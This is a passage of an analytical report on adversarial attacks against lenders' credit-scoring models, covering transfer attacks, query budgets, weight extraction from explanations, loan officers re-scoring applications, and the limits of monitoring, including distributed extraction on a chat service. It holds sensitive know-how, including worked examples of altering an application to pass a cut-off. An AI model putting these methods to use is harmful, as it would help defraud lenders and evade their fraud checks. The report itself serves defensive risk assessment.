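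Guessing the lender's type of model helped less than one might expect. Each tree ensemble was a worse substitute for the other than VIME or RLN was. VIME doesn't always work best either. On a set of phishing web addresses, XGBoost still flagged 72.9% after an attack built on VIME but only 46.6% after one built on another network, TabTransformer. An attacker who sends no queries can't know in advance which substitute suits a given lender. The attacker could instead train several networks and search for a change that works on all of them, as the 2019 loan paper suggests for its explanations.

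In the last row, the random forest still flagged 27.5% of bad loans when the researchers attacked it directly, but only 6.5% when they attacked VIME and transferred the results to the forest. The gradient-based part of the combined attack cannot run on trees, so a direct attack on a forest relies on the slower search alone. A lender that tested its forest only with direct attacks would have overestimated its robustness, even though those attacks had full access to the model and the transfer attack had none.

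Pre-trained models such as TabPFN make it easier to build a substitute because they need no further training. In these tests, TabPFNv2 and TabICL used at most 10,000 examples from a dataset of more than a million. Attacks built on either model cut the share of bad loans that XGBoost flagged by almost half or more.

### How much of the lender's data the attacker needs

Most of those tests give the attacker data that an outsider would not have. The same paper also used TabPFNv2 as both substitute and target, and varied the examples given to the substitute. With no attack, the target flagged 59.6% of bad loans. The attack cut this to 9.2% when the substitute had exactly the target's examples, to 32.6% when it had 10,000 fresh loans from the same source, and to 46.0% when it had a tenth of the target's examples. The attacker's success rate, measured as the relative drop in flagged bad loans,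 was therefore about 85%, 45% and 23%, respectively. Results with the fresh loans also varied a lot from run to run.

Simonetto and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on VIME, RLN and TabTransformer, always building the attack on a different network from the target. The attacker had the target's full training set, a tenth of it, or only other loans from the same distribution. On Lending Club data, all three networks were vulnerable in every case. Training the networks on altered examples stopped the transfer attacks on RLN and TabTransformer, but not on VIME.

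The same study also found that none of the attacks carried over on network traffic records, even when the attacker had all the training data. Direct attacks could still fool some of the models. Transfer is common, but neither a lender nor an attacker can assume it without testing.

Niewzwaag and colleagues use "transfer" in a different sense, for protection that carries over from one attack to another on the same model. They found that protection against one family of attacks barely carried over to another, on loans from both Lending Club and Prosper, another US lending marketplace.

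None of these credit experiments trains a substitute on one lender's borrowers and tests the resulting attack on another lender's model. Simonetto and colleagues suggest that their last case could represent an attacker who uses one bank's public data against another bank, but both sets of loans came from Lending Club. Lenders differ in customers, products and features, which should reduce alignment. The published success rates are probably too high for a complete outsider, and nobody has measured by how much.

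### Evidence from card fraud

*Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models*, published in the *INFORMS Journal on Computing*, describes an attack built with semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on both labelled and unlabelled records. This suits an outsider, who may have many transactions but fraud labels for only a few. On two real datasets, all six supervised models tested (those trained on labelled records) largely lost their ability to recognise fraud.

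Two unsupervised models, which learn without labels, were less affected, possibly because such models flag unusual transactions. A transaction altered to look legitimate to a supervised substitute can still be unusual in other ways. This might be a reason for lenders to run a different kind of check alongside the scoring model. But an unsupervised model cannot replace the scoring model, because it cannot estimate the risk of default by itself.

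*Foe for Fraud* also used card data, transferring altered transactions from a logistic regression to a random forest. Both studies support the general claim that attacks transfer between types of financial model, but their success rates don't apply to lending. A card fraudster chooses the amount and timing of each payment and can make many of them, whereas a loan applicant controls a few entries on a form, and the credit file fixes much of the rest.

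### One vendor's model at many lenders

If two lenders use the same vendor's model, an attacker can use one lender as a substitute for the other. An application gets the same score at both, although their cut-offs may differ. The attacker can test applications at the first lender, learn from its responses and then send a single finished application to the second. The second lender sees nothing unusual because all the testing happened at the first.

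A fraud ring can also reuse a successful change at other lenders that share the model. In the invented scorecard, the change to income and amount requested would work for this applicant at every lender that uses the vendor's model with a cut-off of 621 or below. These lenders would then lose money at about the same time, and each might mistake its losses for ordinary bad luck.

Many vendors adapt a model to each lender, which makes an attack on one lender's model less likely to work on another's. If the vendor re-estimates the weights on the lender's own loans, the scores will differ, although the features and the way the software calculates them may stay the same. A lender can ask its vendor how many other firms use the same features, weights and training data, and whether the vendor would tell it about an attack on one of them.

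Germany is moving towards a more widely shared score. SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, is replacing six scores for industries such as banking, telecommunications and retail with a single one. About a quarter of the companies that used the old scores have switched, and SCHUFA expects half to have done so by the end of 2026. The transition period runs until the end of 2028. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, cites SCHUFA's own count of about 68 million people on whom it holds data, which is nearly every adult in the country.

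### What SCHUFA's published points say about secrecy

SCHUFA used to keep the details of its scoring secret. In 2022 it offered consumers a score simulator, which Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology site, described as superficial. The new score is public, and according to Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, consumers can calculate it themselves. SCHUFA adds up points for twelve criteria to give a total between 100 and 999, and consumers and companies see the same number.

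Expatica, a website for people moving abroad, lists the range for every criterion, and the twelve maximums add up to 999. An attacker doesn't need a substitute model for this score, because the real one is public. If secrecy were the main defence, publishing the model should have made the score easy to cheat.

However, an applicant can make only limited use of the points. Time at the current address is worth up to 94 points, the age of the oldest credit card up to 81 and the age of the oldest bank contract up to 69. The top values require 15 to 20 years. A history without payment defaults earns 264 points. The score doesn't use income or employment, so the most obvious false statements on a loan form don't affect it.

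The points for credit cards show how a published rule can discourage manipulation. According to SCHUFA, a person with no card gets 24 points. Someone who takes out a first card gets none for six months, then 14, and 23 after a year. Opening a dummy account to improve the score would therefore reduce the points for this criterion for more than a year. It could also reduce the points for another criterion, which awards up to 117 points for having few recent inquiries and transactions involving current accounts and credit cards.

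The quality of the records matters more than the secrecy of the weights. According to one complaint collected by vzbv, SCHUFA would correct its record of how long a consumer had lived at his address only if he supplied an official registration certificate, which he had to pay for. This requirement inconveniences honest customers, but without such a check someone could falsely claim 20 years at the same address and gain 94 points.

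Publication makes it easier to raise a score without becoming a better borrower. Some consumers told advisers that they felt pressure not to change providers in case they lost points. A person who keeps an expensive contract for that reason has a better score but slightly less money to repay a loan. Keeping the contract would count as an attack under the definition from Avasarala and colleagues, although nobody has lied. The complaints are individual cases, and vzbv warns that they can't be used to judge how common such behaviour is. Many of the people who complained also said they still couldn't understand their scores, even with the points published.

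Lenders may not be able to keep their models secret. vzbv notes that under EU data protection law, companies cannot simply cite trade secrets to refuse an explanation and must disclose the relevant information in a dispute. Germany's first comprehensive law on scoring takes effect in November 2026 and sets more specific transparency requirements.

Some kinds of secrecy may protect a model better than others. In the 2023 study by Simonetto and colleagues, transfer attacks failed completely when the attacker didn't know the rules linking the features. Hiding those rules would probably do less to stop a real applicant, who doesn't need to know formulas such as the one for the instalment because the lender's software applies them.

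Banks also combine the SCHUFA score with other data. If a bank adds stated income to its own model, an applicant can raise that model's score by overstating their income, without affecting SCHUFA's. Even if the bank keeps its weights secret, an applicant can guess that a higher income helps.

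## How many queries an attack needs and how many a lender allows

An attacker whose first application scores below the cut-off can change it and try again. Their query budget is the number of responses they can get from the real model. Published attacks on models like those lenders use have taken from one to more than 120,000 queries per altered record, depending on the method and the data. Few lenders would answer the same person 120,000 times, but an applicant just below the cut-off may need only two or three attempts.

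### What a response reveals

A bare refusal reveals only that the score is below the cut-off. Other responses reveal more.

| Response | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which side of the cut-off the application is on |
| Score | How much each change helps, even if the lender still refuses |
| Price | Roughly where the score lies, if riskier borrowers pay more |
| Reasons for refusal | Which features cost the applicant points |
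| What would change the outcome | One set of changes that reaches the cut-off |

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a score between 0 and 999 can carry almost ten. An interest rate is in between, because lenders usually set rates in bands.

An attacker who sees only the lender's decisions can still succeed when there are few changes to try. With two one-unit changes allowed on the invented scorecard, only one of the three pairs of changes reaches the cut-off. Finding it takes at most three applications, or two on average if the attacker tries the pairs in random order.

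The number of combinations grows quickly with more features. Ten features give 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. If each feature has five plausible new values, the sets of three alone produce 15,000 different applications, so an attacker needs a better method than trying them all.

### Three ways to use the responses

In a score-based search, the attacker makes a change and keeps it if the score rises. Suppose ten features each add points independently, as in a scorecard, and the attacker may change three of them by one unit each. The attacker can measure every feature's effect with 11 queries, one for the original application and one for each changed feature, then submit the best three changes together as the twelfth. An attacker who sees only the lender's decisions could need 120 queries to find the right three. CoEvA2, the attack on BGL BNP Paribas's overdraft model, is a more elaborate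 score-based search.

A decision-based search works without scores. It starts with one application that the lender refuses and one that it approves, and looks for the boundary between them. Suppose a lender refuses a stated income of 29,000 and approves 45,000. The attacker tries 37,000, which halves the uncertain range from 16,000 to 8,000. Three more queries narrow it to 1,000. Narrowing a range of width $R$ to a precision of $\eta$ takes about $\log_2(R/\eta)$ queries. The attacker then repeats the process with a different mix of changes, looking for a smaller change that still gets approval.

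According to Itzhakev and colleagues, decision-based attacks typically begin with a large change that already fools the model, then use further queries to bring the altered record closer to the original. A real applicant could stop much earlier, because they have the loan once the lender approves the application with an income of 45,000. A smaller lie may be harder to spot, but published query counts include many queries that an applicant could skip.

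Model extraction uses the responses to rebuild the scoring model itself. For a scorecard this takes only simple algebra. The credit file adds a fixed number of points $c$ for a given applicant, so the score is

$$s=c+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3.$$

Four scores are enough to find the invented scorecard's three weights and its constant. The original application scores 607, and raising income, amount and time in job separately by one unit gives 615, 613 and 611, so the weights are 8, 6 and 4. If the lender returns a probability $p$ from a logistic regression, the attacker can convert it to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is also a weighted sum, and use the same method. If the lender returns only decisions, the attacker has to find several points on the approval boundary, each by repeatedly halving the gap between an approved and a rejected application, and learns only the ratios of the weights.

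Tree ensembles have no such short set of equations, so an attacker would have to collect many responses and train a substitute model on them. But a fraud ring can spread those queries over many applications. If it uses 50 queries for extraction and then submits 500 applications, it averages a tenth of a query per application.

### What the published counts measure

Itzhakev and colleagues give the most useful comparison, although none of their data comes from lending. They attacked four tree-based models trained to recognise hateful Twitter users, predict deaths in intensive care and predict video quality. Their two query-based methods, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, rely only on the model's final decisions. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) tested another decision-based attack on several datasets, including one on credit card approval.

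| Attack | Data | Queries per altered record | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | Twitter users | 275–310 | 100% |
| Boundary attack | Intensive care | 902–3,532 | 99–100% |
| Boundary attack | Video quality | 57,628–60,173 | 66–83% |
| HopSkipJump | Twitter users, intensive care | 119,231–121,633 | 98–100% |
| HopSkipJump | Video quality | 16,311–118,374 | 50–68% |
| Transfer | All three | 1 | 3–86% |
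| CoEvA2 | Overdraft requests | Up to 400,000 | 17% |
| Kazoom and colleagues | Credit card approval | Not reported; up to 10 iterations | 96–100% |

The ranges in the first six rows cover the four models, and the query counts are averages. The boundary attack needed about 200 times as many queries on the video data as on the Twitter data, so a lender can't assume a single query count for black-box attacks. HopSkipJump's counts barely varied across eight combinations of model and dataset, so they probably reflect the attack's settings more than how hard each model was to fool.

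These attackers also had more freedom than a loan applicant. Itzhakev and colleagues gave their query-based attacks an unlimited budget. On the Twitter data, the attacks changed about 103 of the 115 features, whereas a loan applicant can change only a few features of an application. An attack that can change fewer features is less likely to succeed, but it also has fewer combinations to try.

Allowing an attack more queries can completely change the result. Simonetto and colleagues tested this on data about botnets, networks of hijacked computers. When MoEvA2, the search part of their attack, ran for its standard 100 iterations, one neural network still recognised 94% of botnet records. The share fell below 40% at 200 iterations and to zero at 1,000. Each iteration scores a whole group of candidates. Few lenders would answer that many queries, so an attacker would have to run such a search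 on a substitute model.

### A credit attack with an unclear query count

The most alarming claim for a lender comes from Kazoom and colleagues, who report that, on the credit card data, their attack changed the decisions of XGBoost in 95.8% of cases, CatBoost in 96.1% and logistic regression in 97.4%, using at most ten iterations. They describe this as a small number of queries. If each iteration were one application, a persistent applicant might be able to submit that many.

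The paper's results report only iterations, but one iteration can involve many queries. According to the paper's analysis, the attack first searches for the boundary by repeated halving and then needs up to $K\times d$ queries to refine the result, where $d$ is the number of features and $K$ is the maximum number of updates to each. With 15 features and at most ten updates to each, refinement alone could take 150 queries.

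The iteration counts are also odd. Attacks on seven of the eight models tested on the credit data averaged exactly 10 iterations, the maximum allowed. This would mean practically every attack used all ten, although the method is supposed to stop as soon as it succeeds. The exception was RoBERTa, a language model used without training for the task. Attacks on it averaged 5.36 iterations, but it had classified only 53% of cases correctly before the attack.

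It's also unclear how much access the attack needs. It uses SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into a contribution from each feature, to choose which features to change. SHAP software normally calculates these contributions by running the model on many variants of an input or, for tree models, by reading the trees themselves. Kazoom and colleagues say that their attacker sees only the model's decisions, but they don't say where the SHAP values come from. If the values come from probabilities or from the trees, the attacker has more access than the paper claims. If they come from extra decisions, the query count should include those queries. An attacker could calculate them on a substitute model, but the attack would then be partly a transfer attack.

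SHAP can also pick the wrong feature. According to the paper, changing the feature with the largest SHAP value moves the output most. In a scorecard, though, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with an average income would have a SHAP value of zero for income, even though each extra unit of income adds 8 points, more than a unit of any other feature.

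The method is meant to keep altered credit records within valid ranges and business rules, but the paper reports no check that it did. Some of the successes may therefore be impossible applications, as happened in the early attacks on BGL BNP Paribas's model. This makes the 96–100% success rate weak evidence of what an applicant could do with ten attempts.

### Whether theory sets a minimum

A mathematical minimum on the number of queries any attack needs would be more useful to a lender than the number one particular attack used. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines a model's query complexity as the smallest number of yes-or-no queries with which some attacker can cause at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge could cause. The attacker making the queries knows the task and the learning method, but not the training data.

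They prove that this number can be large for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the label of the most similar training example. On one artificial task, this number grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on the examples near it, so learning one stretch reveals almost nothing about the next.

The same task is easy to attack if the model is linear, because the boundary is roughly a straight line and the attacker can find two points on it with two binary searches, however much training data there was. A scorecard has the same kind of boundary in more dimensions, so the theory gives little assurance to a lender that uses one. A tree ensemble's boundary is more complicated and might take more queries to learn, but Głuch and Urbanke prove nothing about tree ensembles.

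Their assumptions also don't fit credit. They assume that a perfect rule could separate the two classes, but two borrowers with identical features may behave differently. They measure changes by straight-line distance and don't require the changed application to be valid. Their minimum is also for an attacker who needs changes that work across the whole population, so it doesn't imply a minimum for a single applicant, who needs only one change that works for them.

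The paper describes a way to raise any model's query complexity by adding randomness, but the model may then make up to twice as many ordinary errors. Some lending decisions would also depend on chance, which a lender would find hard to justify to the people it refused.

### The channels a lender actually offers

An attacker can only use responses that the lender gives someone. The main channels for getting these responses differ in what they return and what discourages repeated use.

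| Channel | Typical response | What limits repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Full application | Decision, with a price or reasons | Identity checks and an inquiry on the credit file |
| Quote with a soft check | Likely decision and price | The lender's limits on repeat quotes |
| Broker | Offers from several lenders | The broker's and lenders' records |
| Score simulator | Estimated effect on a bureau score | Usually very little |
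| Re-entry by staff | New score or decision, often at once | The lender's own rules and logs |

A soft check looks at the credit file without affecting the applicant's score. Quotes that use soft checks are therefore the most obvious place for an outsider to experiment, particularly if they show an interest rate. However, a quote may not match the final decision, because the lender may run further checks before paying out. A simulator is less useful because it imitates the bureau's score, and the lender's own model may use other features and weights.

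A fraud ring can submit more queries by using several identities, but the results are harder to interpret because each identity has a different credit file. If the lender refuses one applicant and approves another, the cause could be the change to the form or the difference between the files. The ring needs extra queries to tell which, unless the lender returns scores and the model is simple.

### Loan officers who rescored until they passed

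Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a lender's own staff, a channel that many lenders might overlook. Their data covered 242,011 consumer loan applications to a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's system rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically refused those beyond a cut-off. The rating also helped set the interest rate. Loan officers could not overrule a refusal, but they could change the inputs and ask for a new rating.

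Loan officers often scored the same application more than once. The bank's records contained 442,255 scoring trials, an average of 1.83 per application. The officers' bonuses depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers later defaulted. Officers had to file supporting documents, but the bank checked only a random sample, and only after granting the loan.

In one case, an officer booked a loan after four trials. The officer first entered an application for 4,000 euros from a customer with debts of 23,000 and a monthly income of 1,900. The rating was 12, one step worse than the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to 1,950 and cut the debts to 10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to 19,000, which made it fail, put them back to 10,000 and booked the loan.

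When the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the extra trials moved with it, which helped the researchers distinguish this behaviour from routine correction of mistakes. Before the change, applications first rated 14 averaged 2.09 trials, while those first rated 15, just outside the cut-off, averaged 3.23. Afterwards, the jump was between 11 and 12, from 1.93 trials to 2.76.

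Loans with more than two trials also defaulted more often. Under the new cut-off, 3.67% of them defaulted within 12 months, compared with 2.28% of the rest. Among loans accepted exactly at the cut-off, the rates were 10.11% and 7.83%. Under the old cut-off, they were 12.15% and 7.09%, a larger difference. In most other rating classes, the number of trials made no significant difference. Defaults were also higher when officers spent less time on each trial, and when they had lowered the figures for the customer's debts or costs. Officers could lower those figures by leaving something out, whereas they needed a document to support a higher income.

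Not every extra trial was manipulation, and the study's data can't show how many were. But the pattern fits the first section's definition of an attack, because the rating improved while the borrower's ability to repay did not. The improvement between the first and last trials did not predict defaults, although the rating after the first trial did. A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), found that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

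These officers needed far fewer queries than published attacks, largely because applications just outside the cut-off needed only a small improvement. The officers saw a rating after each attempt, knew which entries were hard to check and faced no penalty for failed attempts. They made fewer attempts for existing customers, probably because more of the rating came from account activity that they couldn't edit. An outside applicant would face more obstacles, so the study doesn't show how many applicants do the same. But a broker or a dishonest employee could give an outsider similar access.

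The bank had a complete record of the trials but hardly used it. Its official systems kept only the last trial for each application. One risk management system stored the others, and most loan officers didn't know it did.

### Why a refused query costs more

For the loan officers, a refusal cost nothing except time. Most attackers face a higher price. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should stop treating all queries as equal. If $Q$ is the total number of queries and $Q_f$ the number that the system flags as bad, the attacker's cost is

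$$Q\,c_0+Q_f\,c_f,$$

where $c_0$ is the ordinary cost of a query and $c_f$ the extra cost of a flagged one. In image filtering, a flagged upload can lead to a suspended account, so $c_f$ may be much larger than $c_0$. In the decision-based attacks they examined, at least half the queries were flagged.

In lending, a refusal is the closest equivalent. Employees at BGL BNP Paribas reviewed only refusals, so they would have seen each failed attempt. A refused application can also make the next attempt harder, because the inquiry stays on the credit file and some scores, including SCHUFA's, are lower for people with many recent inquiries.

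Suppose the invented scorecard deducted one point for each earlier failed attempt at a changed application. The pair that works would score 621 on the first attempt, 620 on the second and 619 on the third, so an attacker who tried it last would fail. The penalty would cut the number of useful queries from three to two, but an honest applicant would also lose a point for each failed application.

Attackers can adapt by sending more queries that they expect the system not to flag. Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, although some of the attacks needed hundreds of times as many unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that even cheap queries can become expensive in such numbers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the few hundred flagged queries left in such attacks are still plenty to alert a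 defender.

A lender could undo much of this advantage by offering unlimited free quotes. An approved quote that the customer never takes up looks harmless, and a refused one may not appear on the credit file. Counting quotes and applications together would help the lender estimate how many queries someone has made.

### What explanations add

In the United States, lenders can't stop explaining refusals, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons. Its official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it allows the lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without saying how it counted against the applicant.

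Such reasons reveal which features the model uses, but they can be a poor guide to how to change the score. One method allowed under the commentary is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the applicant in the invented scorecard matches those people on income but is one unit worse on amount requested and two units worse on time in job. The applicant has lost no points on income, 6 on amount and 8 on time in job, so the lender lists time in job and amount. Changing those two by one unit each adds only 10 points and brings the score to 617. The lender doesn't list income, which is the most valuable feature to change.

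European law may require more detail. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria that giving someone a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. From 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive will also entitle consumers to a clear explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay.

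A precise statement of what would change the outcome can reveal much of a simple model. Suppose the lender tells the applicant the smallest combined change, measured by straight-line distance, that reaches the cut-off. For a scorecard with weights $w$, score $s$ and cut-off $t$, that change is

$$\Delta x=\frac{t-s}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

In the invented scorecard, the applicant needs 13 points, and the changes are about 0.90 units of income, 0.67 of amount and 0.45 of time in job. These are in the ratio 8:6:4, so one explanation reveals the relative weights of all three features. An attacker who saw only decisions would need several binary searches to learn as much. For a tree ensemble, one explanation reveals less of the model but still gives that applicant a change that works.

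Lenders can reduce the risk by choosing which examples to give in their explanations. An applicant who is told that paying off a credit card would have led to approval learns something about the model, but has to pay off the card to benefit. If the lender instead says that a higher income would have been enough, and doesn't verify income, the applicant only has to type a different number.

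## What monitoring can and cannot detect

If an applicant changes a number on the form and applies again, the lender can compare the two applications. When an attack succeeds on the first attempt, there is no earlier version to compare, so the lender has to judge the application by itself or wait to see whether the borrower repays. Lenders can look for attacks in four main ways, which rely on different evidence and miss different attacks.

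| What the lender monitors | Input | Signal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between queries | Stored applications and quotes | Several nearly identical forms | The attacker applies only once |
| Application frequency | Dates, identities, devices | Many applications in a short time | The attacker uses several lenders or identities |
| Implausible combinations | One application's features | Values that rarely occur together | The changed values look ordinary |
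| Later repayment | Outcomes of approved loans | More defaults than the scores predicted | The lender has already paid out |

### Similar applications in a row

Researchers developed similarity monitoring mainly for image recognition, where an attack may send thousands of nearly identical pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design. The monitor stores past queries and measures the distance $d$ between each new query $x_n$ and the stored ones. It raises an alarm if

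$$\min_{j<n} d(x_n,x_j)\le\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold set by the operator, who can then reject the query or ban the account.

PRADA (2019) monitors queries for signs of model extraction. It assumes that the distances between honest queries follow a bell curve and tests whether incoming queries fit that pattern, as Rashid and Such (2023) explain in *MalProtect*. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), such monitors are best at catching large numbers of structured queries, which few lenders would answer anyway. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a monitor that looks for highly similar queries from the same account. Blacklight (2022) compares queries from all users, so an attacker cannot hide by opening more accounts. In some tests, it cut the success rate of leading attacks to 0%.

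Detection results on images have kept improving. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports detection rates of up to 100% with false alarm rates of at most 6%. However, adaptive attackers have defeated several published similarity monitors.

Tests on tabular data are rarer and less encouraging. Rashid and Such tried PRADA, stateful detection and a Blacklight-style similarity check on malware detectors, which take lists of yes-or-no features as input. Attackers who saw only the malware detector's decisions still succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases. PRADA also flagged many honest queries. Rashid and Such think similarity is a weak signal here because these attacks often replace whole features, whereas attacks on images make many tiny adjustments. Their own monitor, MalProtect, combines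 several signals, and the same attack succeeded against it about 18% of the time. The signal with the most influence on MalProtect's decisions was how unusual a query looked, rather than its similarity to earlier queries.

Another approach is to estimate how much of the model a user has learned. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that does this for decision trees. For each end point of the tree, the monitor records the range of values that a user's queries have covered, then estimates how much of the model those ranges reveal. In one test, ten users each sent 1,000 queries as part of an extraction attack. The monitor estimated that a single user had extracted 28% of the model, three users who pooled their queries 51%, and five users 69%. A lender could use a similar monitor on a broker's connection or an automated quote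 service, the channels most likely to carry that many queries.

There seems to be no published test of these monitors on loan applications, which would need a different definition of similarity. Two applications from the same person share a credit file, so they look alike even if the form has changed a lot. A fraud ring may make the same changes to two forms, but the applications can look unrelated because they use different people's files. A lender would probably learn more by comparing the applicant-controlled features separately and recording the direction of each change. The lender could then spot a case like the European loan officer who changed one customer's debts three times before booking the loan, without any machine learning.

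### Why a single application leaves no pattern

In a transfer attack, the attacker searches on a substitute model, so the lender never sees the search. If the attacker then sends only one application, every earlier query in the lender's records comes from somebody else, and the application is no more likely to resemble those queries than an honest one is. Raising the distance threshold $\tau$ doesn't help, because it only flags more people who happen to resemble unrelated applicants.

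If an attack fails and the applicant tries again, the lender has a second chance to detect it. This may happen often, since many of the transfer attacks that Itzhakev and colleagues tested failed on the real model. But if a fraud ring submits one application per member, nobody reapplies, and the lender has to look for a pattern across applicants.

### How often someone applies

Frequency monitoring counts the applications linked to one person, address, phone number or device. For example, a lender might review anyone who applies three times in 30 days. This costs little to run and should catch the most obvious trial-and-error attempts, but only if they go to the same lender.

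Suppose three lenders use the invented scorecard with its cut-off of 620. The applicant, who starts at 607, tries a different pair of one-unit changes at each lender.

| Lender | Changes on the form | Score | What the lender sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Income and time in job | 619 | One refused application |
| B | Amount and time in job | 617 | One refused application |
| C | Income and amount | 621 | One approved application |

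Each lender sees a first-time applicant, but someone with all three forms would see that the same person had stated two different incomes, two loan amounts and two lengths of time in the job.

Few organisations can compare the forms that one applicant sends to different lenders. A credit bureau can see that several lenders requested the applicant's file, but a request doesn't normally include the income stated on the form. Other lenders usually can't see soft checks. A broker, or a vendor that runs the model for several lenders, might hold the complete forms, but contracts and data protection law may prevent them from comparing the forms.

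Pooling the data wouldn't guarantee detection either. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated campaigns spread over 50 accounts on a chat service. Monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none of them. Monitors that looked for accounts acting together caught the simplest campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But colluding accounts made up 14–50% of all accounts in those tests. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable. If 50 of a lender's 100,000 applications are attacks, the share is 0.05%.

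Chat messages are only an analogy for loan applications, but one of Khilar's arguments applies to any data. Suppose a group of honest applicants who behave exactly like a fraud ring appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks. A monitor that catches the ring with probability $\beta$ must flag the honest group just as often, so it raises false alarms in at least $\pi\beta$ of weeks. If the lender tolerates false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks, then

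$$\beta\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If a group of legitimate applications that a monitor can't distinguish from the ring's appears in one week out of ten, and the lender tolerates one false alarm in 100 weeks, no monitor can catch the ring more than 10% of the time. Comparison websites may well create such groups, because they send the same customer's details to several lenders at once.

### Applications that look wrong

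Anomaly detection automatically looks for unlikely combinations of values, such as a 23-year-old who claims 15 years in the same job, even if nobody has written a rule against them. Because it needs only one application, it can in principle catch a transfer attack before the lender pays out.

Itzhakev and colleagues tested two common methods. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags records that are quickly separated from the rest. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds records, flags those it rebuilds badly. The researchers compared each altered record only with honest records in the class the model had assigned it. In lending, that would mean comparing a newly approved application with other approved applications. False-alarm rates ranged from 0.07% to 4.99%, depending on the data and the class. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each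 method flagged, with the isolation forest first.

| Attack | Twitter users | Intensive care | Video quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 100% / 50% | 95–97% / 50–78% | At most about 25% for either |
| HopSkipJump | About 50% or less for both | 20–30% / rarely above 15% | Slightly below the boundary attack |
| Transfer, random features | 14–29% / 20–40% | 50–65% / weak | Near 0% for both |
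| Transfer, important features | Up to 20% / up to 25% | Below 30% for both | Near 0% for both |

Transfer attacks that changed the most important features were generally among the hardest to catch. On the Twitter data, transfer attacks changed only about seven features per record, far fewer than the query-based attacks. A lender that tests its anomaly detector on query-based attacks could therefore get a much better result than it would against a transfer attack.

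The researchers also flagged any record with a feature whose SHAP value (its contribution to the model's output) fell outside the range seen among honest training records in the same predicted class. The table below gives ranges across the four target models and, in the last row, also across four ways of choosing the important features.

| Attack | Twitter users | Intensive care | Video quality |
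|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 26–100% | 0–29% | 5–67% |
| HopSkipJump | 31–97% | 0–19% | 2–88% |
| Transfer, random features | 64–100% | 4–22% | 0–3% |
| Transfer, important features | 22–100% | 0–18% | 0–90% |

On the video data, SHAP flagged 90% of one type of transfer attack against one model, while neither anomaly detector caught more than a few. Against another model, SHAP caught fewer than 1% of the same attacks, so a lender would need to test it on its own model. Comparing records within the predicted class usually improved detection. For one random forest, it raised detection of the boundary attack from 0% to 67% but lowered detection of the random transfer attack from 14% to 0%.

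The paper reports detection rates for the SHAP check but no false-alarm rate, which could be high. With 1,000 honest records, the next honest record has about a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside their range on a given feature. With 46 features, as in BGL BNP Paribas's overdraft model, its chance of falling outside the range on at least one could reach about 9%.

None of these data come from lending, where an attack may be even harder to spot. In the invented scorecard, the successful attack raises stated income by one standard deviation. If incomes roughly follow a bell curve and the applicant starts at the average, about one applicant in six states an income at least that high. The lender would notice only if the income seemed inconsistent with other information, such as the applicant's occupation.

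A lender with a tree ensemble can also look for unusual behaviour inside the model. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) describes a method that records which end point an application reaches in every tree. Most possible combinations of end points never occur in the training data. An ensemble of eight small trees trained on about 20,600 Californian housing records, for example, had 385,214 possible combinations. The method finds the training record with the same predicted class that shares the most end points with the application, then counts the trees in which the two differ. A high count suggests an attack. In tests on eight datasets, the method beat several other detectors, including an isolation forest. But none of the datasets concerned lending, and the attacks were limited by how far they could move a record, not by what an applicant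 could realistically change.

### What repayment can reveal

Repayment is more direct evidence of whether an approved applicant deserved the score, but it comes late. Some borrowers who never meant to repay might miss the first instalment, about a month after receiving the money, but others will pay for a while first.

Ordinary defaults can also hide an attack. Suppose a lender approves 60,000 honest applicants, each with a 3% chance of default, and 50 attackers who all default. It should expect about 1,800 honest defaults, but even if borrowers default independently, chance alone would typically move that number by about

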